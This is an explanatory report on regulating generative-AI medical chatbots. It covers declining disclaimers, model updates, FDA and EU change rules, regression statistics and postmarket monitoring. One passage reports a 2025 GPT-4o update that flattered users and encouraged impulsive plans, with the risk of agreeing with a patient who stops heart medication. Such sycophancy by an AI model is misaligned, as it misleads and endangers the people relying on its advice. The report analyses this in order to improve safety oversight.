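Many companies rely on a simpler kind of label, a disclaimer in the answer that the model is not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models include one. They asked each model 500 medical questions that patients commonly search for, and repeated each question three times. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model in the study, but in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. They were rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions (2.5% across all years) and also rare in answers about emergencies (4.8%).

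The size of the fall in disclaimers depends partly on which models the researchers tested each year. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. But the rate also fell between versions of a single model. GPT-4o's May 2024 version included a disclaimer in 11.7% of answers about mammograms, and its November version in none. A manufacturer that had relied on those disclaimers would have lost them in an update.

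The result also depends on how a disclaimer is defined. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* did, and found a disclaimer or referral in 99% of answers. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) measured disclaimers and referrals separately in 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. The models recommended a professional in 85% of answers but stated that they were unqualified in only 11%. So models have largely stopped describing their own limits but still send people to doctors. This change is probably good for patients, because "see a doctor" tells them what to do, unlike "I am an AI".

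The warnings a model gives depend on how the user asks. In *Curbside Chatbots*, models recommended a professional in 95% of answers to patients and carers but 66% of answers to clinicians, so a patient who writes like a clinician may not get the advice. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested newer models on low back pain and found disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images. A manufacturer that relies on a warning should therefore not depend on the model to generate it.

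### Whether warnings change what people do

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 500 people to see either a generic disclaimer or a set of cards explaining the risks of language models. The cards lowered trust in the models' health information by 0.45 standard deviations, which means that about two-thirds of the disclaimer group trusted the models more than the average person who saw the cards. Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on a model, and among people who prefer not to think analytically, those who saw the cards were less confident.

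The experiment probably overstates what a label can achieve, because participants had to wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance, which few apps would require. Lower trust would not benefit users if it applied equally to good and bad advice. The researchers also measured attitudes, so the results do not show whether the cards helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to judge 15 chatbot answers, some with disclaimers. The disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Participants generally trusted accurate advice more, but 27.0% judged an inaccurate answer about chest pain to be accurate, and 35.7% did so for one about a headache with disturbed vision. This is weak evidence about disclaimers because the researchers did not vary them independently of accuracy and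 tone. They also did not have a clinician check which answers were accurate.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey, found that moving a disclaimer or making it bolder had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 given by those who saw one in a banner at the top. The survey mainly shows that researchers should not measure a warning's effect by asking people how much it influenced them.

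Displayed uncertainty may work better than a fixed warning because it can vary by answer. Zhou and colleagues report in their review of earlier experiments that showing a system's confidence can bring trust closer to its real accuracy and reduce over-reliance. Explanations tended to increase reliance without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. But displayed uncertainty helps only if it rises when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Models' own disclaimers may not do this. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, DeepSeek's disclaimers had almost no correlation with how often its answers were potentially harmful.

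### Risks that a label cannot carry

A warning can reduce a risk when users can recognise the situation it describes and act. A parent knows that her child is six, so an "adults only" warning gives her a reason to stop using the tool for the child. The specimen's warning about diabetic ketoacidosis is much less useful, because a patient who asks the chatbot about her symptoms probably doesn't know she has the condition.

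A general warning doesn't tell users which conversations contain unsafe advice. Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe advice in 1% of conversations and shows "this advice may be wrong" in all of them. A user can either see a doctor every time, which makes the chatbot pointless, or follow its advice every time and take the full 1% risk.

The MDR addresses this problem for other devices used by laypeople by requiring, where appropriate, a way for the user to verify that the device is working properly. People with diabetes can test a glucose meter with a control solution of known glucose level, but patients have no comparable check for a chatbot's advice. In its draft guidance, the FDA also accepts that users may be unable to verify a complex model's recommendations. It adds that verification is harder when users have little training, when they must act urgently and when the model changes through updates,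 all of which can apply to a patient triage tool.

Doctors can check more than patients can, but they cannot measure a tool's error rate. A clinic that sees three cases of ketoacidosis a year would need decades to discover that its tool misses 5% of them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that healthcare provider groups similarly told the FDA that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. The providers have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but they are right that a warning does not enable them to find such faults.

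Regulators should accept a warning as a safety measure only if the manufacturer shows that it changes what users do. Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021), in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, used a suitable design. Participants asked voice assistants medical questions known to produce potentially harmful answers, the researchers added a disclaimer to some answers at random, and participants reported what they would do. A manufacturer should also include correct answers, to check that the warning does not put people off good advice. If the warning fails this test, the manufacturer has to fix the fault, block the use or show that the risk is acceptable without the warning.

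### The manufacturers' reply

Manufacturers can fairly object that few people read long labels, and that every extra line makes the important ones harder to find. A patient with chest pain will not study a table of error rates. Before the first conversation, the manufacturer can show patients two or three sentences covering who should not use the tool, which languages it supports, and when to call an ambulance without consulting the tool first. The full label can be available to everyone else, including hospitals choosing between products and researchers checking the claims.

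A second objection is that test details could help attackers. This is a good reason to withhold the wording of successful attacks and the kinds of document that carried them, but not the results. If a manufacturer reports that hidden instructions changed the advice in 3 of 300 attempts, an attacker still does not know which three worked. The regulator can see the full test file, and hospital security teams can receive the relevant parts in confidence.

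Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to disclose little. If one company reports that its chatbot missed 0.4% of emergencies and its competitor reports nothing, a buyer may conclude that the first product is more dangerous. Regulators can prevent this by requiring all manufacturers of the same type of tool to report the same figures.

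## Model updates: keeping the evidence valid when the software changes

When a device's answers change, the test results on its label may no longer be valid. Whether anyone finds out depends largely on what caused the change.

### What can change a device's answers

Suppose the triage chatbot on the specimen label runs on a rented foundation model, follows a prompt (its standing instructions) and looks up guidelines in a library. Any of five changes could make its advice worse.

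| Change | Who makes it | Does the manufacturer know? | Would rerunning the original tests reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New foundation model | The manufacturer | Yes | Yes, if the tests cover the affected situations |
| Silent change to the rented model | The model developer | Often not | Yes, with the same limit |
| Edited prompt | The manufacturer's engineers | Yes, but they may think it trivial | Yes, with the same limit |
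| Changed library | The manufacturer, or whoever publishes the guidelines | Usually | Only if a test case depends on the changed document |
| Different patients or medical practice | Nobody working on the software | Only by watching the device in use | No |

Editing a prompt can change a tool's failure rate more than switching to a new model. In the tests with invented details in patient records, one cautionary instruction changed the failure rate far more than the move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 did. Yet engineers edit prompts often and may not think of an edit as a change to a medical device.

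A developer can also change a rented model without replacing it, for instance by adding a safety filter. Hall Render lists other parts that can change, including the manufacturer's own guardrails, the code that coordinates the parts and the user interface.

When patients or practice change, a device's answers can become wrong even though it still gives the same answer to the same question, so this is not behaviour drift in the strict sense. Suppose a new guideline says that people with a certain symptom should call an ambulance instead of waiting for an appointment. The chatbot's old answer is now wrong, but it still matches the original answer key. The manufacturer has to update the key as well as the software.

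### Evidence that updates change behaviour

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first draft, they reported that the share of prime numbers GPT-4 recognised fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that these measures exaggerated the change. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that switched its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime" would seem to have lost an ability it never had. When the researchers added numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell sharply between the two versions, from 84% to 51%. Many of the June programs failed only because the model had put formatting marks around them, which a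 user could delete.

The critics were right that a model's behaviour can change without a loss of ability, but this distinction matters less for a medical device. If the surrounding software is built to read a bare glucose value and the model returns a formatted sentence, the device can fail however capable the model is.

In a better-known case, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that its standard tests and a small user trial had both given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide the release specifically measured sycophancy. A medical manufacturer that reran only its accuracy tests would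 probably have missed the problem too, and a chatbot that agrees with a patient who wants to stop her heart medication is dangerous.

Studies that put the same medical questions to successive models show that one update can both help and harm. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning*, found that GPT-5 scored about 29 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on reasoning questions that combined medical images with patient details. But GPT-5 also accepted invented details more often than GPT-4o when it had no cautionary instruction. Smaller updates can matter too. GPT-4o lost its disclaimers about mammograms between two versions that had the same name.

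These studies tested models on their own. A finished device has prompts and filters that could reduce or worsen the effect of an update, so a manufacturer cannot rely on published figures for the size of the change.

### When an American manufacturer must apply again

A change needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer itself makes this judgment and keeps records that FDA inspectors can demand. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to decide.

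The manufacturer first considers what it intends the change to do. If the aim is to improve clinical results significantly or reduce a known risk, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k). It then considers unintended effects, including those on other parts of the software. RAPS reported from the 2016 draft of the guidance that updates affecting only cybersecurity usually need no application, nor do changes that only restore the last cleared version. A manufacturer probably needs to apply if the change could create a hazardous situation, require a new safety measure or affect how the device works clinically.

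Replacing the chatbot's foundation model would almost certainly meet this test. If the manufacturer chose the new model because it gives better advice, it intends a significant effect, and even if it chose the model because it is cheaper, it cannot rule out such an effect. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* lists a precedent from outside language models. In January 2026 the FDA cleared a version of Qure.ai's X-ray software in which, according to the public summary, the company had replaced the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into data. The company may also have had other reasons to apply for clearance.

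Prompt edits are harder to judge. Suppose the manufacturer learns that its chatbot misses diabetic ketoacidosis and adds a sentence telling the model to ask about thirst and vomiting. Because the edit is meant to reduce a known risk, it would probably require a new 510(k) under the guidance, and patients would have to wait for the fix. Regulators still have good reason to want evidence, since the edit could lead the chatbot to send many people with stomach flu to hospital, but a full application is a slow way to get it.

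The rule works worst for changes that the manufacturer isn't told about, because it covers a device that is "about to be significantly changed or modified" and so assumes that the manufacturer knows beforehand. If a developer updates the model without notice, the manufacturer could be selling a significantly changed device without knowing that it needed to apply. Lenz describes a similar gap in the FDA's quality rules. After release, those rules require new testing when the design changes, but a generative device can drift without a design change.

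According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering a range of controls for changes to generative devices, from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to authorisation before the change. The evidence on prompts suggests that the choice of control should depend on how much a change alters the device's answers, because the type of change doesn't reliably predict its effect.

### The three parts of a change control plan

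A PCCP lets the FDA review future changes in advance. Congress gave the agency the power to authorise such plans in a law passed in December 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that a plan can accompany an application by any of the three routes to market. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain the same three parts as the 2024 version did, and the 2024 version describes them at length.

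The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA wants a limited number of specific, testable changes, which must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make the changes, whether software or a person will make them, and whether all users will get the same version. For the chatbot, one entry might be "replace a guideline in the library when its publisher issues a new edition, up to four times a year".

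The second part is the modification protocol, which covers how the manufacturer will collect data, do any retraining, test the new version and release it. The pass marks are in the plan, so the manufacturer cannot choose them after seeing the results. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. Ten updates that each lower performance by half a percentage point could all pass a test that allows a one-point drop from the previous version, yet together they would leave the device five points worse.

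If a version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release it. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) notes an exception: the manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. The law firm also notes that the FDA recommends a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, where applicable.

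In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. A shorter prompt and a larger library might each be harmless alone, but the shorter prompt could omit an instruction the model needs to choose between two conflicting guidelines in the larger library.

A plan is legally part of the device. If a manufacturer departs from it, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek a court order. Changing the plan itself usually requires another application.

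A company that uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA originally cleared, without any later changes made under the plan. This could cause particular trouble for language models, because if the model developer has since retired the model inside that version, nobody can run it. The company would then have to rely on published figures, which barely exist for UpDoc.

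### European tests for changes

Under the MDR, a manufacturer must tell its notified body about substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices the system covers. For some higher-risk devices, it also needs approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. Under a separate rule, devices certified under the previous directives lose their transitional permission if their design or intended purpose changes significantly. European guidance on that rule counts a changed algorithm as a significant change, but not a security update or the correction of an error that poses no safety risk. Few language model tools are old enough for this rule to apply, but it gives a fair idea of how a notified body might view a new foundation model.

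From August 2028, the AI Act will also require a new conformity assessment when a medical device undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the manufacturer did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that its manufacturer set out in advance do not count as substantial modifications, so a documented plan works much like a PCCP. It is less clear that a model "continues to learn" when its developer replaces it.

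The two laws can classify the same update differently. A new model might give equally safe advice but stop producing the logs that the AI Act requires. This update could be a substantial modification under the AI Act without being a significant change in safety or performance.

The Commission's proposed reform would bring the EU closer to the American system. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains that notified bodies would sort changes into three groups: those a manufacturer can make without notice, those it can make without prior approval, and those that need approval first. A manufacturer and its notified body could also agree on a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). A Commission official told RAPS that this would cover software, including AI.

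National regulators have agreed on common principles in the IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). They want acceptance criteria that are quantitative, statistically sound and clinically meaningful, and ongoing checks on cumulative changes. The IMDRF warns that some countries may not accept such plans. A manufacturer that updates its chatbot under a plan in the United States may therefore have to keep the old version running elsewhere. It can do this only while the model's developer still offers the old model.

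### Could a plan cover a new foundation model?

The examples of suitable changes in the FDA's guidance include retraining a model on more data of the same kind, accepting input from new equipment, and adding a subgroup of the existing patient population. None of the examples clearly covers a change of language model, and UpDoc's authorised plan does not list one either. According to Hall Render, the FDA recognises that it may be hard to specify generative AI changes fully in advance.

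The main argument against including a replacement model in the plan is that the model may not exist when the manufacturer writes it. Reviewers can judge a proposal to retrain a known network on 10,000 more X-rays because they know roughly what could go wrong, which they don't for an unknown model. The manufacturer will also have chosen many of its test cases because the old model struggled with them, and a new model may have different weaknesses.

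The law requires a device updated under a plan to stay within its intended use and remain safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA says more comprehensive testing may support a broader set of changes. A manufacturer could therefore define a change by the job the model does and the tests it must pass, instead of naming the model.

This would be reasonable for a device like UpDoc, whose model mainly records what patients report. A few thousand recordings could show whether a new model records these reports as accurately as the old one. UpDoc's plan requires a 100% pass rate on regression tests, which rerun old cases to check that nothing has broken. That suits fixed code but may be too strict for a language model. A model that handles each of 1,000 cases correctly 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of passing them all.

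For a chatbot that gives open-ended advice, the plan would need much tighter conditions. The new model would have to work in the same languages and pass the original tests, new cases that nobody used for tuning, and the short study with volunteers. The manufacturer would release it to a small share of users first and keep the old version ready. Even then, the FDA should see the results before the first replacement, because until a model has actually been replaced, nobody can know whether the tests catch what goes wrong. The IMDRF suggests that a manufacturer can submit its plan with its first change instead of with its original application. That timing would suit language models, since the manufacturer would have data on how a new model affects its own device.

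A silent update by the developer could not fit any plan, because the manufacturer could not test it before patients used it. King & Spalding doubts that the FDA's approach fully supports even software designed to learn continuously, because the manufacturer must verify the entire device for each change.

### How to read a regression test

Suppose the manufacturer of the triage chatbot runs the same 1,000 cases on the old and new versions. The old version gets 920 right and the new one 915. The totals differ by only five, but a case-by-case comparison shows that many more results changed.

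| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 855 | 65 |
| **Old version wrong** | 60 | 20 |

The update broke 65 answers and repaired 60. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results like these, uses only these 125 cases. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of the 125 answers would be equally likely to be broken or repaired. The test statistic is (65 − 60)² / (65 + 60) = 0.2, which gives a p-value of about 0.65, meaning that two equally accurate versions would produce a gap at least this large about 65% of the time. To be statistically significant, the split would have to reach about 74 to 51.

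The test does not show that the new version is as good as the old one. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. If the plan allowed a loss of no more than two points, the new version has not met that condition. Narrowing the margin of error to one point either way would take about 4,800 cases.

McNemar's test also treats every error as equally serious. Suppose doctors sort the 125 cases by what the wrong answer would have done to the patient.

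| Type of error | Right before, wrong now | Wrong before, right now |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | 9 | 1 |
| Less serious delay | 16 | 14 |
| Needless alarm | 40 | 45 |
| Total | 65 | 60 |

The new version raises slightly fewer needless alarms but misses many more emergencies. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 cases are emergencies and exactly one of them is missed by both versions. The old version then missed two in total and the new one misses ten, so the miss rate has risen from 1% to 5%. If the chatbot's users have 20,000 emergencies a year, the new version would wrongly tell 800 more people to wait.

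An exact McNemar's test on the ten emergencies gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the manufacturer should not wait for statistical significance before acting. If the update had made four correct emergency answers wrong and corrected none, the p-value would be 0.125, but four newly missed heart attacks would still be a good reason to stop the release. The plan should set a separate limit for severe errors, and doctors should read every answer that changed from right to wrong.

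Some of the 125 changes may be random variation between runs. Suppose that, for 300 of the cases, each version is right nine times out of ten. If each version is run once, about 27 of those cases would go from right to wrong by chance alone, and about 27 from wrong to right. The manufacturer can measure this variation by running the old version twice and comparing the results. It should also run each dangerous case many times, since a fall from 20 safe answers in 20 runs to 12 in 20 is very unlikely to be chance.

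When an update introduces new errors, it also does a kind of harm that its corrections do not offset. Doctors who have used a tool for a year know roughly where it is weak and check its answers there. After an update, they may keep checking for the old weaknesses and trust the tool on cases it now gets wrong.

### Pinned versions and notice clauses

A manufacturer that rents its model can ask the developer for a fixed, dated version, a practice called pinning. This prevents most silent changes. A product that used a dated version of GPT-4o in April 2025 would not have received the sycophantic update. But the developer may still change other parts of the service, such as its safety filters, so the contract should cover those too.

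Pinning also has drawbacks. A pinned model's knowledge becomes outdated as new drugs and guidelines appear, and the model remains open to attacks that the developer has blocked in later versions. The manufacturer can update the library to cover some of the missing knowledge, but it cannot repair the model itself.

A notice clause requires the developer to announce changes in advance. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard on quality management for devices. Where applicable, the standard already calls for a written agreement that a supplier will give notice before making changes that affect whether its product meets the agreed requirements. A foundation model clearly warrants such an agreement. The FDA could ask manufacturers to include it in their applications, which would be easier than regulating the developer directly. Small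 manufacturers have little power to negotiate with a large developer, but a requirement that applied to every manufacturer would give developers a commercial reason to offer standard terms.

The length of the notice matters as much as the promise to give it. Anthropic's published policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Bean and colleagues needed about eight weeks to collect their data from volunteers, and the FDA took 85 days to review UpDoc. A manufacturer that had to repeat both steps would need about 140 days, plus the time to write its application.

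### Nightly tests

In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unexpected change to a cloud provider's model. In Question 24 of its discussion paper, the FDA now asks the public about the wider problem of developers' changes.

Nightly tests are good at detecting that something has changed, especially if they compare wording as well as accuracy. Suppose a manufacturer sends the model 50 fixed questions each night with the randomness turned off, and compares the replies with stored ones. If one reply differs on a normal night but 30 differ after a change of model, the manufacturer would know at once that it needed to run the full test. A nightly accuracy score would be much less sensitive, since a fall from 920 to 915 correct answers looks like normal variation.

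The alarm threshold should be set carefully, because a nightly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon stop taking alarms seriously. Running the test also sends its questions to the developer, so the manufacturer should leave its hidden safety cases out of the test.

The main weakness of nightly tests is that patients may use a new model before it has been tested. If the chatbot holds 20,000 conversations a day, nearly all of a day's users could receive advice from an untested model before the alarm sounds. The alarm is also of little use unless the manufacturer can return to the old version, switch to another tested model or turn the device off. Nightly tests are therefore more suitable as a backup for pinning than as a substitute for it.

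### The proposed master file

The FDA's idea of a voluntary master file for foundation models draws on drug regulation. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compares it to the file that a maker of gelatin capsules might give the FDA, so that reviewers can check what is in the capsules while the recipe stays secret from the drug companies that buy them. Innolitics says FDA staff suggested this route in the minutes of a 2024 meeting about a device built on another company's model.

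A file could describe the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare, its results for different patient groups and its safety guardrails. It could also show whether audit logs are available and include commitments to announce updates. One file could serve dozens of manufacturers, so reviewers would not have to piece together the same facts from each application.

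The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks in Question 25 what would make a voluntary file useful. One reason is the small size of the medical market, but developers also have legal reasons to withhold information. Those facing copyright claims have reason to avoid disclosing where their training data came from, and a written list of medical failures could help an injured patient's lawyers if a court ordered its release. A developer that files must also keep the file current with every new version.

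Innolitics thinks helping customers through FDA review could set a developer apart. This is plausible for companies that already sell to hospitals, but it would be more convincing if the FDA asked for less information. Version dates, update commitments and known medical failures would help reviewers more than the architecture, which is little help in predicting whether a chatbot will miss a heart attack.

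Even a complete file would not keep a manufacturer's evidence valid after a model update. Capsules rarely change, and the holder of a drug master file must notify every company authorised to refer to it when the contents change. The holder of a voluntary file for a language model would need the same duty, and would have to give notice before the new model goes live. Otherwise, the file would describe a model that patients no longer use.

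### When the developer retires a pinned version

Pinning a rented model version only postpones the problem, because the provider eventually retires every version. The manufacturer then has to switch to another model, whether or not it is better. If its PCCP does not cover the switch and the FDA has not cleared a new application by the retirement date, the manufacturer must withdraw the device or sell an unauthorised one.

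The manufacturer can prepare in two ways. It can keep a second model tested and ready, preferably from another developer, and include the switch in its PCCP. Or it can run a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) it holds, so that nobody else can change or retire it. The second option gives more control, but the manufacturer has to pay for the computers and protect them, and the model may be less capable than the best rented ones.

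Regulators should ask for a retirement plan before sale that covers what happens to patients if no replacement is ready. UpDoc's patients can type in their glucose readings, so the company could probably turn off the language model and keep the insulin rules running. The triage chatbot has no such fallback, so its manufacturer would have to close it and should tell users in advance where else to get urgent advice.

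## Monitoring and incident reporting after release

Regulators have two ways of learning about faults in devices already on sale. In incident reporting, someone who notices that a device may have hurt a patient tells the manufacturer or the regulator. In active monitoring, the manufacturer looks for faults before anyone complains, for instance by having doctors read a sample of conversations.

Incident reporting works fairly well for an infusion pump that stops, because a nurse can see the failure, but much less well for generated text. If the triage chatbot tells a woman with early diabetic ketoacidosis to see a doctor within two days, she may arrive at a hospital by ambulance the next morning. The staff will treat her without learning that she asked a chatbot. A doctor who read the conversation would probably spot the mistake within a minute.

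### What the law requires

American manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes have to report deaths and serious injuries too, but doctors' offices and patients do not. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

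When a manufacturer finds a fault, it may start a recall. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a device where it is, for example with a software patch, so a recalled device can stay in use. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves and must tell the FDA within ten working days if the recall is meant to reduce a risk to health. The FDA can also order a recall when a device is likely to cause serious harm.

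None of these rules requires a manufacturer to measure how often its device is wrong. The FDA can require this for one type of device through special controls. Section 522 of the device statute also lets it require a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on sale (Paragon Health Institute, 2025). The FDA's non-binding 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends that manufacturers have a "postmarket performance monitoring plan" (*From Bench to Bedside*).

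The EU's MDR requires both monitoring and incident reporting. Every manufacturer must have a surveillance plan and actively collect data throughout the device's life. For devices above Class I, it must also write a periodic safety update report, which summarises what it found, how many people used the device and whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. Manufacturers must also file a trend report if they find a statistically significant rise in minor incidents that could change the balance of benefit and risk. This duty fits language models well, because a bad update may cause thousands of slightly worse answers before it causes a death. But the manufacturer chooses the statistical method and the threshold.

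Similar regulations have applied in Great Britain since 16 June 2025. They require a surveillance plan for every device, set deadlines close to the EU's, and cover devices with either a CE mark or a British one.

Two articles of the AI Act will also apply to medical devices from August 2028, along with the Act's other high-risk duties. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use, and lets device manufacturers do this as part of their existing surveillance. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, but for medical devices it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because the MDR already covers injuries. A provider might therefore have to report a chatbot that gave worse advice to patients of one ethnic group, even if nobody could prove an injury.

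| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | Regular safety report |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed | None for most devices |
| EU (MDR) and Great Britain | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for a serious public health threat | Every two years for Class IIa, every year for IIb and III |
| AI Act, from August 2028 | 15 days, for breaches of fundamental rights | None, but a monitoring plan is required |

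### How well reports capture AI faults

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined US incident reports on 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Of the 943 reports, more than 98% concerned fewer than five devices, and most concerned two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Among devices without AI, a similarly small number accounted for about 85% of reports.

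The large number of reports does not show that these two products were dangerous. Their manufacturers may have been unusually diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate the rate of reports per use. A product with few reports may still have a serious problem. A remote heart monitoring platform had only two, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

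The reports contain little useful information. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. Reports on other devices were also incomplete, but less so. In both reports recorded as deaths, the family or the manufacturer had said that the death was unrelated to the device.

Other counts also show that most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found at least one reported adverse event for 5.2% of 691 devices. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine learning devices. Of those reports, 16% described actual harm and 4% described a near miss. The paper concludes that such reports cannot show how common harm is.

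Recalls are a second source of evidence on the same problem. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls. Manufacturers started 79 recalls (43.4%) within a year of the device's clearance, and 108 were still unresolved when the study ended. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm these numbers, although the researchers had taken them from the FDA's database.

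The share of early recalls somewhat exaggerates the danger of the first year, because many of the devices were new and the researchers could only have seen their early recalls. Their survival analysis, which corrects for this, shows that manufacturers recalled about 3.4% of devices in the first year and another 3.1% over the next two years combined. The risk in the first year was therefore about twice the yearly risk afterwards, which is a good reason to monitor new devices most closely.

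Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared recalls with safety reports in MAUDE and safety notices that manufacturers had published in 18 European countries. Of 43 recalled devices, 22 appeared in neither source. Some of their manufacturers may have found the fault through their own testing, which is what a regulator would want, but hospitals that relied on public reports would have had no warning about these devices. The most common problem among recalled devices was that people had not used them as the manufacturer expected, which a test of the software alone would miss.

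Nearly all of this evidence concerns software that reads scans or takes measurements, so it provides little information about how often language models fail in use. Reporting problems are likely to be worse for language models.

### Why a plausible wrong answer rarely becomes a report

An incident report depends on several steps, any of which can fail. The user has to suspect that the answer was wrong, connect it with what happened afterwards, know where to report it and take the trouble to do so. The manufacturer then has to decide that the law covers the event. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells 1,000 people to wait before seeking care, and 100 of them come to serious harm. If one in five of those harmed suspects the chatbot, and one in ten of those who suspect it reports it, the manufacturer receives two reports, which will not look like a pattern among a million users.

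Users are poor at noticing when a medical chatbot is wrong. *Do No Harm?* (2026) compared user reviews of 1,000 popular medical chatbots with automated measures of how often the chatbots made things up, and found almost no correlation. The number of reviews mostly reflected how many people used a chatbot, so the share of bad reviews would have been a fairer measure. Still, a company cannot treat good reviews as evidence that its chatbot's answers are right.

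Clinicians miss errors too. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. They found harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. The clinicians who accepted these recommendations presumably thought they were correct and saw nothing to report. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* points out that even staff who notice harm often fail to connect it with a device or do not know how to report it.

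The legal definition creates a further obstacle. Babic and colleagues ask whether a device malfunctions when it estimates an 80% chance that a patient has a disease and he turns out not to have it. Nobody can tell from one patient, but if the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly faulty. A language model that gives bad advice once in twenty runs has the same problem, because the manufacturer may call each bad answer normal variation and the user sees only one run.

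Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every quarter any substantial changes they have made to a device's training data or the setting in which people use it. These reports would help researchers interpret incidents but would not reveal incidents that nobody noticed, so the FDA is considering active monitoring.

### The FDA's options for active monitoring

According to Crowell & Moring, the FDA describes three possible parts of a monitoring programme in its discussion paper: periodic re-benchmarking, clinician review of sampled conversations, and monitoring for drift. The agency also asks whether software could do some of this monitoring.

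In re-benchmarking, the manufacturer reruns its premarket tests on a schedule and compares the scores with the original pass marks. This takes few resources and shows whether the device's answers to the same cases have become worse, but not whether users have started asking different questions.

Independent clinicians can review a random sample of real conversations and grade the answers against the same rubric used before sale. According to RAPS, members of the FDA's advisory committee suggested something similar in 2024, along with a central database of errors. Review is expensive, and the reviewers see only what the user typed. They can judge whether the chatbot asked about thirst and vomiting, but they usually cannot find out whether the patient had ketoacidosis.

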